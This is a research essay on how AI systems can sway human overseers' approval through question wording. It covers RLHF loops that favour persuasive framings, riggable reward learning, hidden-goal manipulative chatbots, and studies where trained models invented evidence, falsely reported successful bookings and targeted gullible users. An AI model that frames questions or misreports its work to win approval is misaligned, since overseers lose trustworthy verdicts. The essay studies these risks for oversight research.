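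The bell curve may also be the wrong shape, and here the error could go the other way. Survey experiments suggest that most rewordings have almost no effect and a few have a large one. In an extreme case, 95% of wordings would have no push and the rest would push by 0.89, half of them towards "yes". The standard deviation would still be 0.2, but 100 random wordings would have a 92% chance of including a favourable one, which would turn an even split into 81% "yes". With only 10 wordings, the chance would be 22%. If this picture is closer to the truth, limiting the number of wordings would help more than the normal model suggests, and so would finding and banning the few powerful phrases.

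### Machines that learned to steer choices

A system could also search for wordings by testing them on simulated judges instead of real ones. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested this kind of optimiser, although theirs controlled rewards and the order of events instead of words. They first trained a neural network on records of people doing a task, until it could predict people's choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second system, the adversary, to steer the simulated person, and tried the adversary on new volunteers.

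In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiley face when they won a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, aiming to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over 100 rounds, a restriction that resembles a rule that all wordings must be equivalent. The adversary got round this by putting rewards on the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the person was likely to miss them.

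The 157 volunteers chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. The simulated people chose it 76.4% of the time, so about three quarters of the simulated gain carried over to real ones. That fraction plays a similar role to *r* in the model, though it isn't a correlation. It also depends on a good simulation. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm, instead of a model of human choices, got the simulated people to choose the target only 58.1% of the time.

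The gain was smaller in a second task, in which people pressed a key for one shape and held back for another. The adversary raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7 just by rearranging when the rare "hold back" shapes appeared. This adversary received no information about how each person was responding, so it used one strategy for everybody.

The third task was a ten-round investment game in which the adversary received three times whatever the person invested and decided how much to pay back. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained it to earn as much as possible, it paid back generously at first, then sharply less, and nothing in the last round. They also trained a version to make the two players' earnings equal, and it narrowed the gap, so the same method can serve the person's interests if the designer sets a different goal.

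A good guess about human psychology can work as well as an elaborate search. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues describe a competition with 3,521 participants and a very similar task, again with 25 rewards on each side. They designed their entry by hand around the idea that people like regularity. It gave rewards in a simple pattern on the target side and stopped the pattern whenever the person tried the other side. Their entry won, drawing 69.8% of choices to the target, practically the same as Dezfouli and colleagues' 70%. People who stuck to one side earned less than those who tried both. A system may therefore not need an elaborate search if it can get most of the gain from a well-known tendency, such as people's preference for defaults.

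These experiments show that an optimiser can exploit people's habits even when the rules keep the options equal, and that what it learns in simulation partly transfers to real people. They don't provide a value for *s*. Each person made at least ten choices in a row, and in most tasks the adversary could respond to earlier choices, whereas a question put to a judge may have only one chance to work.

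### Agents with a hidden goal

Experiments on manipulation by chatbots are closer to AI oversight, since the chatbot influences people through language. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 233 people to make three decisions each, about either purchases or emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, talked to an agent based on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. Some agents had instructions to help. The others had a hidden goal of steering the person towards a particular harmful option, and half of these also had a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

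With the helpful agent, people moved to a harmful option in 28.3% of financial decisions and 12.8% of emotional ones. With the agent that had only a hidden goal, they did so in 61.4% and 42.3%. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different percentages for the financial decisions, but the ones here match the effect sizes it reports.) Adding a list of tactics did not raise these rates, which were 59.6% and 41.5%. A system that benefits from a certain answer may therefore find effective methods without being told about them.

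Participants seldom mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. In the financial decisions, 13.2% did so when the agent had only a hidden goal, compared with 28.9% when it also had the list of tactics. The textbook tactics thus seem to have made the agent's motive easier to notice without making the agent more effective. Nobody asked participants directly whether they suspected anything, so the true shares who did may be higher.

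Sabour and colleagues' results don't show how much framing contributed, because their agents could also argue, flatter, change the subject and invent facts, and had each participant's personality scores. The decisions were also hypothetical.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, used a stricter comparison in nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Their control group read information cards that favoured one side, while the other groups talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which also argued for one side. Selective facts alone therefore can't explain a difference between the groups. The model changed beliefs and behaviour, though results differed between countries and between policy, finance and health. How often it used manipulative techniques didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded,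 so a developer who scans an AI system's questions for suspicious phrases might miss the questions that influence judges most.

### Argument or phrasing

Trials of political persuasion come closer to separating what a system tells people from how it words it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues to 76,977 people in the United Kingdom. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that rely more on presentation, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Across all conditions, the number of checkable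 claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

These trials also tested choosing the best of *k* in practice. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the system wrote 12 or 20 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This selection added 2.3 points to the shift in opinion for open-source models, but only about 0.6 points for the leading companies' models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the leading companies' models wrote replies too similar to give the reward model much choice. That would fit the formula, which gives a small gain when *s* is small.

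A rough conversion makes these gains comparable with the wording model. Assuming that people's answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of about 30, the gain of 2.3 points from choosing among 12 replies implies that *r* × *s* is about 0.05. The smaller gain implies about 0.01. At those values, choosing from 100 wordings would turn an even split into 55% or 51%, far below the 69% in the first table. Selecting a reply at every turn should have produced a larger gain than a single choice would. However, the researchers compared only replies written under the same instruction, and they expect choosing across instructions to achieve more.

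Part of that gain came from argument, since the selected replies also contained more claims (1.15 more per conversation for the open-source models). Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that each extra claim is associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, so the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 points of the 2.3-point gain. The rest could come from better claims or better phrasing, and the data don't show which.

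A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. After about eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, the difference was still 4.1 points. But an AI limited to about 51 words per message and a human writing speed did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7).

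That is fairly good evidence that the AI's advantage came from how much material it could supply and not from a superhuman choice of words. A question to a judge is usually short, so much of this advantage would disappear. Short messages could still do harm, because the coached debaters shifted opinions by 9.7 points and the restricted AI matched them.

Information may matter less when the aim is to get someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. People who reported learning more from a conversation tended to change their attitudes more, but they weren't more likely to sign. The conditions that changed attitudes most also did not produce the most signatures. Approving an agent's plan is arguably more like signing a petition than reporting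 an opinion. If so, a system may not need good arguments to win approvals.

People's choices between options can also shift a great deal. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), about 2,000 people chose a book in one of five experimental conditions. Across conditions, the share who chose a sponsored book ranged from 22.4% to 61.1%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. As in the other trials, the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effects of everything else the system did.

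The opinion trials also differ from question framing in that everyone answered the same final question and only the preceding conversation varied. They measure how far a system can change what people think, but not how wording affects the way they turn an opinion into a "yes" or a "no". That effect of wording seems to explain the whole gap between "forbid" and "allow". The trials could therefore overstate the power of a short question, which has little room for arguments, and understate it for questions whose wording moves the cut-off between "yes" and "no".

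### The closest thing to a direct test

No published experiment appears to have let an AI system write or select equivalent wordings of a question and then measured how people's verdicts changed. The closest is a 2021 study of ballot measures, *Adaptive Experimental Design*, by Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green. In June 2018 they asked 1,000 people on Mechanical Turk whether they would vote for a higher minimum wage and for a "right-to-work" law, which bans compulsory union membership or fees. They adapted 10 descriptions of the first measure and 8 of the second from real proposals, and an algorithm searched for the most popular ones.

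The algorithm, called Thompson sampling, starts by treating all wordings alike. After each batch of answers, it calculates the probability that each wording is best, and shows the wordings to the next batch in those proportions. A wording that does well early therefore gets more people, while the others still get a few in case the early results were luck. The researchers assigned a tenth of the people purely at random to compare the two methods.

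The search found no clear winner for the minimum wage. The leading wording had only a 22% chance of being the best, and 86.5% of people supported it, according to the corrected figure in *Errata for Adaptive Experimental Design*. For the right-to-work law, the proposal that stood out opened with a promise that nobody would lose "life, liberty, or property" without due process, and its two versions got 92.6% and 93.4% support. But a test of whether wording made any difference was inconclusive for both measures, partly because such a test has little statistical power when most people see the same wording.

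The proposals weren't equivalent either. One minimum-wage measure, for example, set a higher rate for employers who didn't provide health benefits. The pairs closest to pure rewordings differed only in whether they described the right-to-work law as a constitutional amendment, and the two versions of the winning proposal did about equally well.

The minimum-wage results still allow a rough estimate of *s*. Eight of the ten wordings had at least 80% support. If those eight ranged from 80% to about 90%, the standard deviation of the pushes would be about 0.2, or 0.13 after removing the sampling error expected with about 100 people per wording. Some of that variation comes from real differences between the proposals, so *s* is probably lower for equivalent wordings.

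Simulations by Offer-Westort and colleagues show how hard small advantages are to find. They gave the algorithm nine options and 1,000 people. When one option succeeded 20% of the time and the rest 10%, the algorithm identified the best one in 97% of runs. When the best option succeeded only 11% of the time, the algorithm identified it in 19% of runs, not much better than the one in nine expected from guessing. A system with that much data would therefore reliably find a wording with a ten-point advantage but usually miss one with a one-point advantage, though it would lose little by missing it.

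A direct test wouldn't need any new methods. Researchers could have an AI system write 50 wordings of one question, have people who don't know the purpose remove any that aren't equivalent, and show each remaining wording to 200 judges. If *s* is 0.1, the true approval rates on an evenly split question would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, and chance would add about 3.5, so 10,000 verdicts would be enough to detect the spread. They would then need to test the wording with the highest approval rate on new judges, because the highest of 50 noisy results is usually partly luck. The errata give an example with two options that each succeed half the time. In a very small trial that gives both options equal chances, whichever looks better has an average observed success rate of 75%.

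## How training on human verdicts rewards framing and absorbs it

Ordinary training already works like a search for persuasive wordings, even if the developer never sets one up. It varies a system's behaviour and makes whatever earns approval more common. When the system writes both the work and the question about it, the question's wording is part of that behaviour.

### From a question to a reward and back

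Suppose the system that summarises medical trials at first asks "Is this summary acceptable?" half the time and "Does this summary have serious faults?" the other half. As in the earlier invented figures, 70% of reviewers pass a summary when asked whether it is acceptable, and 55% when asked whether it has serious faults. The developer then trains the system to imitate only the exchanges that ended in a pass, which is one of the simplest training methods.

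In the first round, 200 exchanges produce 70 passes from the question about acceptability and 55 from the question about faults. The question about acceptability therefore appears in 70 of the 125 examples, or 56%, and a system that imitates them will use it 56% of the time. If *p* is the current share of one wording, *a* its pass rate and *b* the pass rate of the other wording, the share after another round is

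*p*′ = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

The favoured wording's share rises to 62% after two rounds and 92% after ten, although the summaries are no better than at the start. A smaller advantage has the same effect more slowly. With pass rates of 52% and 50%, the share reaches 60% after ten rounds and 88% after fifty.

No step in this loop involves planning, and the system doesn't need to know that wording affects people, or even that a person is answering. The same arithmetic would apply to a program that picked one of two stored sentences at random. So a developer who found no sign of scheming in the system's reasoning still wouldn't know whether training had selected the question for its effect on people's answers.

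Full RLHF adds a reward model and a penalty for drifting from the starting point. A reward model that reads the whole exchange, question included, can learn that exchanges with the word "acceptable" tend to end in a pass. It then rewards that word in every later exchange it scores, including those that no person ever sees. The penalty limits how far this goes. In theory, training ends when the odds of using one wording over the other are

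final odds = starting odds × e^(*d*/β)

where *d* is the difference in average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a pass earns one point, *d* is 0.15. From an even start, a β of 0.5 holds the favoured wording to 57%, while a β of 0.1 lets it reach 82%. But the penalty would restrain a real improvement that earned 15 more passes per hundred summaries just as much, so a developer can't use it to suppress framing alone.

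### How the developer's question shapes the reward

The wording of a question can affect what the system learns even when the developer writes it, as in an ordinary comparison of two responses. Wording causes problems when it changes which qualities reviewers care about, because it then raises some responses above others. Wording that made reviewers more generous to every response would do little harm, since the gap between the two scores would stay the same.

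*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simple game. A delivery van loses points for each move, earns points for collecting coins, and earns the most for reaching its destination. After learning the rules, people compared pairs of short routes that had the same length and starting point.

People can sensibly compare such routes in at least two ways. They can add up the points earned so far, as most RLHF methods for tasks of this kind assume they do, or they can judge how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best available ones. The two comparisons can give different answers. For example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket was a poor decision either way.

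The researchers asked three groups of nine people a different question each. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group supplied about 440 usable comparisons.

The points earned so far predicted 54.8% of the control group's choices correctly, and 65.2% of the choices of people asked about immediate outcomes. The difference was statistically significant, though Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe it as relatively small. Asking about decision-making made no significant difference. Decision quality predicted 69.9% of the control group's choices and 68.7% of the choices of people asked about it, so most people may already have been judging by it.

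Each group had only nine people, and the statistical tests treat each comparison as a separate observation even though each person made dozens of them. A couple of unusual people could therefore account for part of the 10-point shift. Two heavier interventions had larger effects. Showing people the points earned on each route raised agreement with that standard from 48.6% to 75.3%, and training people to use the standard raised it from 53.7% to 75.5%.

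The altered questions also changed what a system learned. The researchers fitted reward functions to batches of each group's answers, then checked how often a van that followed the learned reward drove almost as well as possible. Both reworded questions led to good driving more often than "Which path do you prefer?", provided the learning method assumed the matching standard. The researchers compared curves without a significance test, so the improvement from the decision-making question could be due to chance.

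In a follow-up with ten people per group, the map had tunnels that sent the van to a random place. Two of the questions didn't have the effects that the researchers, who study preferences for a living, had hoped for. "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people judge by how good the van's prospects were at the end of the route, including any luck in the tunnels. It didn't do so significantly, but it did significantly shift answers towards judging the quality of the decisions. A different question, which was meant to encourage people to judge the decisions, had no significant effect.

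Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted better training data, and nobody in their experiment gained from a particular answer. They proposed questions and voted on a shortlist of three for each standard, without searching for strong wordings. An optimiser that tested many candidate wordings on people, as in the selection model above, would probably find larger shifts.

However, these questions ask people about different things. "Which path do you prefer?" lets people choose their own standard, while a more specific question sets one for them. A consistent person could think that one route had the better immediate outcome and the other showed better judgement. The experiment is good evidence that the wording of a question can affect the learned reward, but part of the effect comes from this difference in what people were asked.

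### Ratings that change with the panel and the description

When judges have no firm view, a reward model can learn from answers that mean very little. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply survey research on non-attitudes to RLHF data and argue that developers should check whether the answers they collect are preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

Ghafouri and colleagues take their main evidence from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people recruited through the crowdsourcing platform Prolific rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, relative to how much that person's ratings varied overall. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on a 100-point scale. Filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm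 for 18.6% of requests, according to the paper.

The 18.6% figure may be too high. The appendix compares simulated panels of five raters drawn from everyone with panels drawn only from the consistent half or only from the inconsistent half. Panels of consistent raters reversed the majority on 17 of the 150 requests, and panels of inconsistent raters reversed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding these two counts together. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters would have flipped the majority on about 11% of requests.

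The measure of consistency may also be flawed, because two requests about privacy can differ greatly in harm. A careful rater who tells them apart may look less consistent than one who marks all such requests as dangerous. That could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The result still shows that a verdict can depend on which judges a developer counts. Traits such as age, education and politics explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer couldn't easily pick consistent judges in advance.

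Another analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues comes closer to measuring the effect of wording, using three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another version of it.

Individual ratings moved in both directions, so for two of the three pairs the averages differed by about one point or less. Only the reactor pair showed a clear overall shift, from 79.6 to 64.7. A system optimizing for low harm ratings could exploit that shift, but it would gain nothing on average from the larger number of people whose ratings changed erratically. One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the choice is debatable. One pair consists of a question about the degrees of a bank's senior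 executives and another about the education of its chief executive. These are equally harmless but different questions.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a wording test with only 15 people and two pairs of requests. The average shift was 17.7 points, and it was statistically significant for one pair. But they report that about 13% of participants, or two people, changed any rating by 15 points or more. These figures are hard to reconcile unless those two people changed their ratings by a very large amount. The test is too small to estimate how much wording matters.

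In all these pairs, the wording of the request changed while the question about its harmfulness stayed the same. This setup still resembles a request for approval, where the agent describes the command but doesn't write the question. The reactor pair suggests that a more technical or less alarming description can make the same danger look smaller.

### When a framed verdict is a mistake

Whether a shift in verdicts is an error depends on what the verdict is for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for the people who rate AI outputs. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge, provide independent evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide how the system should behave.

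OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, is Coyne's main example of extension. The designers said they were training the model on their own preferences, and they preferred to hire people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Under extension, a reviewer's verdict on the medical summary is wrong if the designers would have given a different one. If the pass rate changes with the wording of the question, the designers can read the summary themselves and overrule any reviewers they disagree with. They should still be careful how they word the question for themselves, because the wording may affect their verdicts too.

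If the reviewers provide evidence about a fact, such as whether the summary reports the trial correctly, the right answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and a developer can check the verdicts against the trial.

Evidence about public opinion is harder to correct. A developer who wants to know what share of people would find an output offensive can poll a representative sample. But if people form their opinion while answering, that share may change with the wording, and the best the developer can do is report the range across several wordings.

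Under the authority model, the raters are what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Their decision counts because they represent the population and because the designers have agreed to respect it, so nobody can overturn it just by showing that another answer was better. So a change in wording that shifted their verdict wouldn't make it factually wrong. But if an AI system with an interest in the outcome picked the question, the procedure would be unfair, much as a referendum would be if one campaign wrote the ballot paper. Coyne argues that designers undermine raters' authority when they select them for agreement or overrule them. Letting the system choose the wording seems to undermine it in the same way.

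Wording can also change which of these roles a judge takes on. Coyne suggests that "Which best fits company policy?" encourages people to extend the designers' judgement, that "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" calls on their knowledge, and that asking whether the system should be able to produce an output invites them to decide. A reviewer might think the medical summary misleading and still concede that it fits the policy. The questions differ in meaning, so a judge can answer them differently without being inconsistent. But a system allowed to choose among them could pick the one that puts its judge in the most lenient role.

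Many instructions leave the rater's role unclear. Coyne gives the example of InstructGPT, whose raters were told to make sure outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but not whose idea of harm to use. Some raters may then apply company policy and others their own conscience, so the reward model is trained on a mixture of the two. When the instructions leave this open, any later hint in the wording can influence raters more.

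### Choosing the question that sets the easier goal

In the cases so far, the system gains from a question by getting its work approved. It can also gain from a question asked before the work starts, if the answer determines what will count as success. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, for systems that learn their goal while pursuing it.

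Armstrong and colleagues use the running example of a child who will adopt whatever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 points to a child who has learned to value banking, and being a doctor is worth 1 point to a child who has learned to value medicine. The child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", so a child who wants as many points as possible asks the mother. By choosing which parent to ask, the child chooses the goal, even though asking looks like learning. They call such a learning process riggable.

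An agent can make the answer it prefers more likely by choosing which question to ask. Suppose an agent must find out whether a user wants a short summary or a detailed one, and later earns a point if the user is satisfied with the result. It satisfies 90% of users who asked for a short summary but only 60% of those who asked for a detailed one, because detailed summaries are harder to write. It can ask either "Is a short summary enough?" or "Do you need a detailed summary?" If 60% of users say "yes" to whichever question they get, the first question leads to a short summary 60% of the time, and the second only 40% of the time.

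| Question | Short summary | Detailed summary | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is a short summary enough?" | 60% | 40% | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78 |
| "Do you need a detailed summary?" | 40% | 60% | 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 |

Training would favour the question about short summaries. The gain of 0.06 is the wording shift (0.2) multiplied by the difference in how easy the two jobs are (0.3). If either is zero, the system gains nothing from its choice of wording. This rigging would be hard to notice from satisfaction scores, because they go up even though some users who would have been better off with a detailed summary never receive one.

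Armstrong and colleagues give an exact condition for an unriggable process. Let *h* be the full record of what the system did and observed, π its policy (its rule for choosing actions), and *e*(*h*) the average of the reward functions that the process might settle on after that record. The process is unriggable if

Σ P(*h* | π) *e*(*h*), summed over all *h*, is the same for every policy π

In the example, one wording gives a mixture of 60% "reward short summaries" and 40% "reward detailed summaries", and the other gives the reverse, so the process is riggable. It would meet the condition only if both wordings gave the same mixture.

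A learner can also meet the condition by allowing for the effect of a question's wording on the answer. If it knew how strongly each wording pushed users towards "yes", it could work out what a "yes" revealed about the user. Under the rules of probability, its average belief after asking would then equal its belief beforehand, whichever question it asked. Letting software choose questions is therefore not a problem in itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that choose both the comparison and the person to ask, to learn as much as possible about the reward from a limited number of answers. The choice becomes dangerous when the system gains from a particular answer and the learning method ignores how the question influenced that answer.

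Riggable systems can behave oddly in other ways. Armstrong and colleagues trained simple agents in a small grid where asking a parent took several steps. When the agent already knew that the mother would say "banker", it still walked over to ask her, because only her actual answer would fix the goal. It ended with 9.5 points instead of the 9.9 it could have earned by going straight to the money. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went for the money. It expected 4.9 points under its own uncertain goal but scored −0.1 under the goal its parents would have given it. An AI system trained this way might similarly learn not to ask a question when the likely answer would make its job harder.

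An unriggable process can still go wrong, because the condition covers only averages. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent can secretly swap the goals so that it is rewarded for losing. Each goal remains equally likely, so the process is still unriggable, but the agent now only has to lose on purpose, which is easy. Similarly, a question with a confusing double negative might lead people who wanted short summaries to request detailed ones, and vice versa. If users were evenly split, the totals would look normal even though almost everyone got the wrong kind of summary.

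Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. They call a process uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the goal and the system can only discover them. One way to build such a process is to define the goal by what a person would have said if the system had not acted, for example in reply to a standard question. The system could still ask something else, but the answer would only be a clue to how the person would have answered the standard question. This is hard to put into practice, because nobody observes that answer if the standard question isn't asked. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and people usually want to keep that ability.

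### What trained systems have learned to exploit

Experiments have shown that systems do learn to exploit judges in practice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then paid 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes for each answer, and ten students to check the programs, with ten minutes for each program.

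After training, people approved the outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% in one version of the reading task, and by 18.3 percentage points for programs. Without being told to mislead anyone, the models had learned to invent or cherry-pick supporting evidence, and to write programs that failed in general but passed the simple tests people tended to try. People accepted these wrong answers even though they had the passage in front of them, could run the programs and earned more for correct verdicts.

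In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Their training worked much like the loop described above, through random variation and reward. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who wanted encouragement and to claim that a failed booking had succeeded.

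One of its tactics was a leading question. After failing to book a trip, the model might ask, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" A user who gave up the trip would never complain about the failed booking. This is close to the rigging example, since the question steers the user towards a goal the system can satisfy. But it also raises a new consideration, the weather, so it is more than a change of wording.

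When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, the model also learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. If a system chose its wordings for each judge in the same way, the average wording shift across all judges would hide a much larger shift among a few. The manipulative models often passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another AI model to filter the training conversations helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

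These results have limits. Williams and colleagues simulated users with language models and deliberately made some of them gullible. Wen and colleagues used real people, but their models had about seven billion parameters and were far weaker than those of 2026. Their experiment also kept the question to the judge the same throughout, so everything the models gained came from their answers.

A more recent experiment shows that training can spread a habit that judges don't like. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, prepared a model that tended to mention "AI" in its good responses and leave it out of its bad ones. GPT-4.1, standing in for human raters, chose the better responses. When two responses had similar content, it preferred the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. Yet after training, the share of responses that mentioned "AI" rose from 19% to 100%, because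 the ratings recorded which response was better but not why. People surveyed also mostly picked the responses that mentioned "AI", which were the good ones.

The same could happen to a question. Suppose an AI system began like the honest colleague described earlier, who asks "Is this acceptable?" more often about good summaries than about bad ones. The summaries that reviewers passed would often have come with that question, so a reward model could learn to favour the wording itself, and training would then make the system ask it about every summary. This could happen even if the wording had no effect on reviewers. Hahm and colleagues planted the link between keyword and quality, and the effect disappeared when they removed it, so their experiment doesn't show how often such links arise naturally.

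A system that behaves well elsewhere may still word its questions unfairly. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding tested six leading models of 2026 in 13,590 scenarios, including bargaining, debate and sales. The most manipulative models in one setting were often not the most manipulative in another. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055, and the most manipulative model in debate was the least manipulative in sales. In the bargaining game, explicitly banning manipulation eliminated lying in every model, while telling models that accuracy would affect their grade made little difference. The experiment compared finished models, so it can't show whether training on human verdicts caused any of this.

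None of these experiments isolates the wording of a question. Wen and colleagues' models changed their answers, Williams and colleagues' model could output anything, and Hahm and colleagues planted a keyword in responses. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did vary the question, but people chose the wordings, and the changes in wording also changed the question's meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues list one example that changes only the rating question, from how much a person likes an answer to how much they prefer it, but they report results only for the pairs of harmful requests.

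To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to keep the summaries fixed, let the system choose only among equivalent questions, and train it on real people's verdicts. If the loop works as calculated, the question the system chose most often would change over the rounds, and the pass rate would rise with it. Researchers would also need a second group of judges who always saw the same question, because a rise in both groups would have to come from something other than the wording.

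## Letting an opponent contest the wording

If training on verdicts favours whichever wording wins approval, developers could train a second system that is rewarded each time the judge rejects the first system's work. Suppose the system that summarises medical trials asks "Is this summary acceptable?" because that question gets more approvals. Its opponent could put "Does this summary have serious faults?" next to it. Both systems would then be searching for wording that favours their side, and their effects on the judge might cancel out.

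The earlier model of choosing among wordings gives a rough idea of how well this could work. Suppose each system uses the best of 100 wordings, *s* is 0.2, and the two pushes add up in the reviewer's mind. On average they cancel, and an evenly split question stays at 50%. On any one question, one side usually finds a somewhat better wording, which typically moves the result by about 5 points either way. Without an opponent, the first system would gain 19 points every time. The pushes cancel only if the opponent searches about as well as the first system. If the opponent can choose among only 10 wordings, the first system keeps a push of 0.2 × (2.51 − 1.54) = 0.19 and gets 58% approval.

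Real reviewers may not add the effects of the two questions together like this. They might notice that the questions favor different answers and reread the summary, or they might be swayed by whichever question is more striking.

### When people hear both frames

The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault complained in 2004 that framing experiments usually give each person one frame, whereas in politics each side offers its own. They asked Americans whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. 85% were in favour when the question began "Given the importance of free speech", compared with 45% when it began "Given the risk of violence". Others heard both considerations, and their answers depended much more on their own values, such as whether they put freedom or public order first. A second experiment, about government spending on the poor, gave a similar result.

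The 40-point gap reflects more than wording, because free speech and the risk of violence are different reasons. But the result fits Zaller and Feldman's theory that people average whatever is on their mind. Hearing one frame gives people an extra reason to weigh, and hearing both makes them decide which reason matters more.

Dennis Chong and James Druckman found in 2007 that competition between frames helps less when one frame is stronger than the other. Their frames were arguments about a plan to limit urban growth and about an extremist rally, and they first asked people how effective each one was. Preserving open space was a strong argument for limiting growth, and the economic cost was a strong one against. Other adults and students then read different combinations of the frames. When they read two strong opposing frames, their opinions stayed close to those of people who had read neither.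 When they read a strong frame and a weak opposing one, their opinions moved toward the strong frame, and repeating the weak one made little difference.

A "strong" frame in these experiments is one that people find persuasive, whether or not it is sound. Competition between an honest system and a dishonest one would therefore protect a reviewer only if the honest system could find wording that was about as persuasive. The honest system might be at a disadvantage because its wording has to fit the facts.

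Both pairs of researchers varied which reasons people heard. The best evidence on equivalent wordings comes from an experiment Druckman published in 2004. Some people read a problem, such as the choice between disease programmes, in only one frame, while others read it in one frame and then in the opposite one. Seeing the second frame greatly reduced the effect of the first. This is encouraging for protocols in which an opponent can restate the question. However, both frames in the experiment described the options completely, whereas an agent's one-line description of a command may give a judge much less information.

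The opponent's timing also matters. In later experiments, Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks, and most people gave too much weight to the latest one because the earlier one's effect had faded. A reviewer who hears an objection on Monday and approves a plan on Friday may get little protection from it.

### Warning the judge

An opponent can also attack a wording without offering another, for example by telling the reviewer that its rival worded the question to win approval. Experiments with warnings have had mixed results. In 2010 Fei-Fei Cheng and Chin-Shan Wu tested warnings about framing on people choosing products online. A mild warning was enough for people who felt involved in the choice, but those who felt less involved needed a stronger one. If that holds for AI oversight, a mild warning would not help judges who click through permission prompts by reflex.

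Warnings have worked less well against anchoring, a related bias in which a number people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. In 2000, Joey George and colleagues had a computer program warn people about anchoring while they estimated the value of a house, but the warnings helped very little.

One likely reason is that people who are warned learn which way they may have moved but not how far. Suppose the wording has raised a reviewer's score for the summary from 5 to 6 out of 10. A warned reviewer who subtracts two points ends up at 4, which is just as wrong. The opponent also gains if the reviewer subtracts too much, so it has no reason to describe the bias accurately and would issue the same warning about a fair question.

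A description of an AI system's reliability can itself be a frame. *Impact of Warning Messages on Reliance Level on Decision Aids* (2020) cites a study by Septiari and Goedono in which auditors' final decisions depended on whether they read a positive or a negative description of a decision aid's reliability. Judges may therefore reach different verdicts depending on whether a developer tells them before a debate that a system is "right 75% of the time" or "wrong 25% of the time".

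### Debates between people

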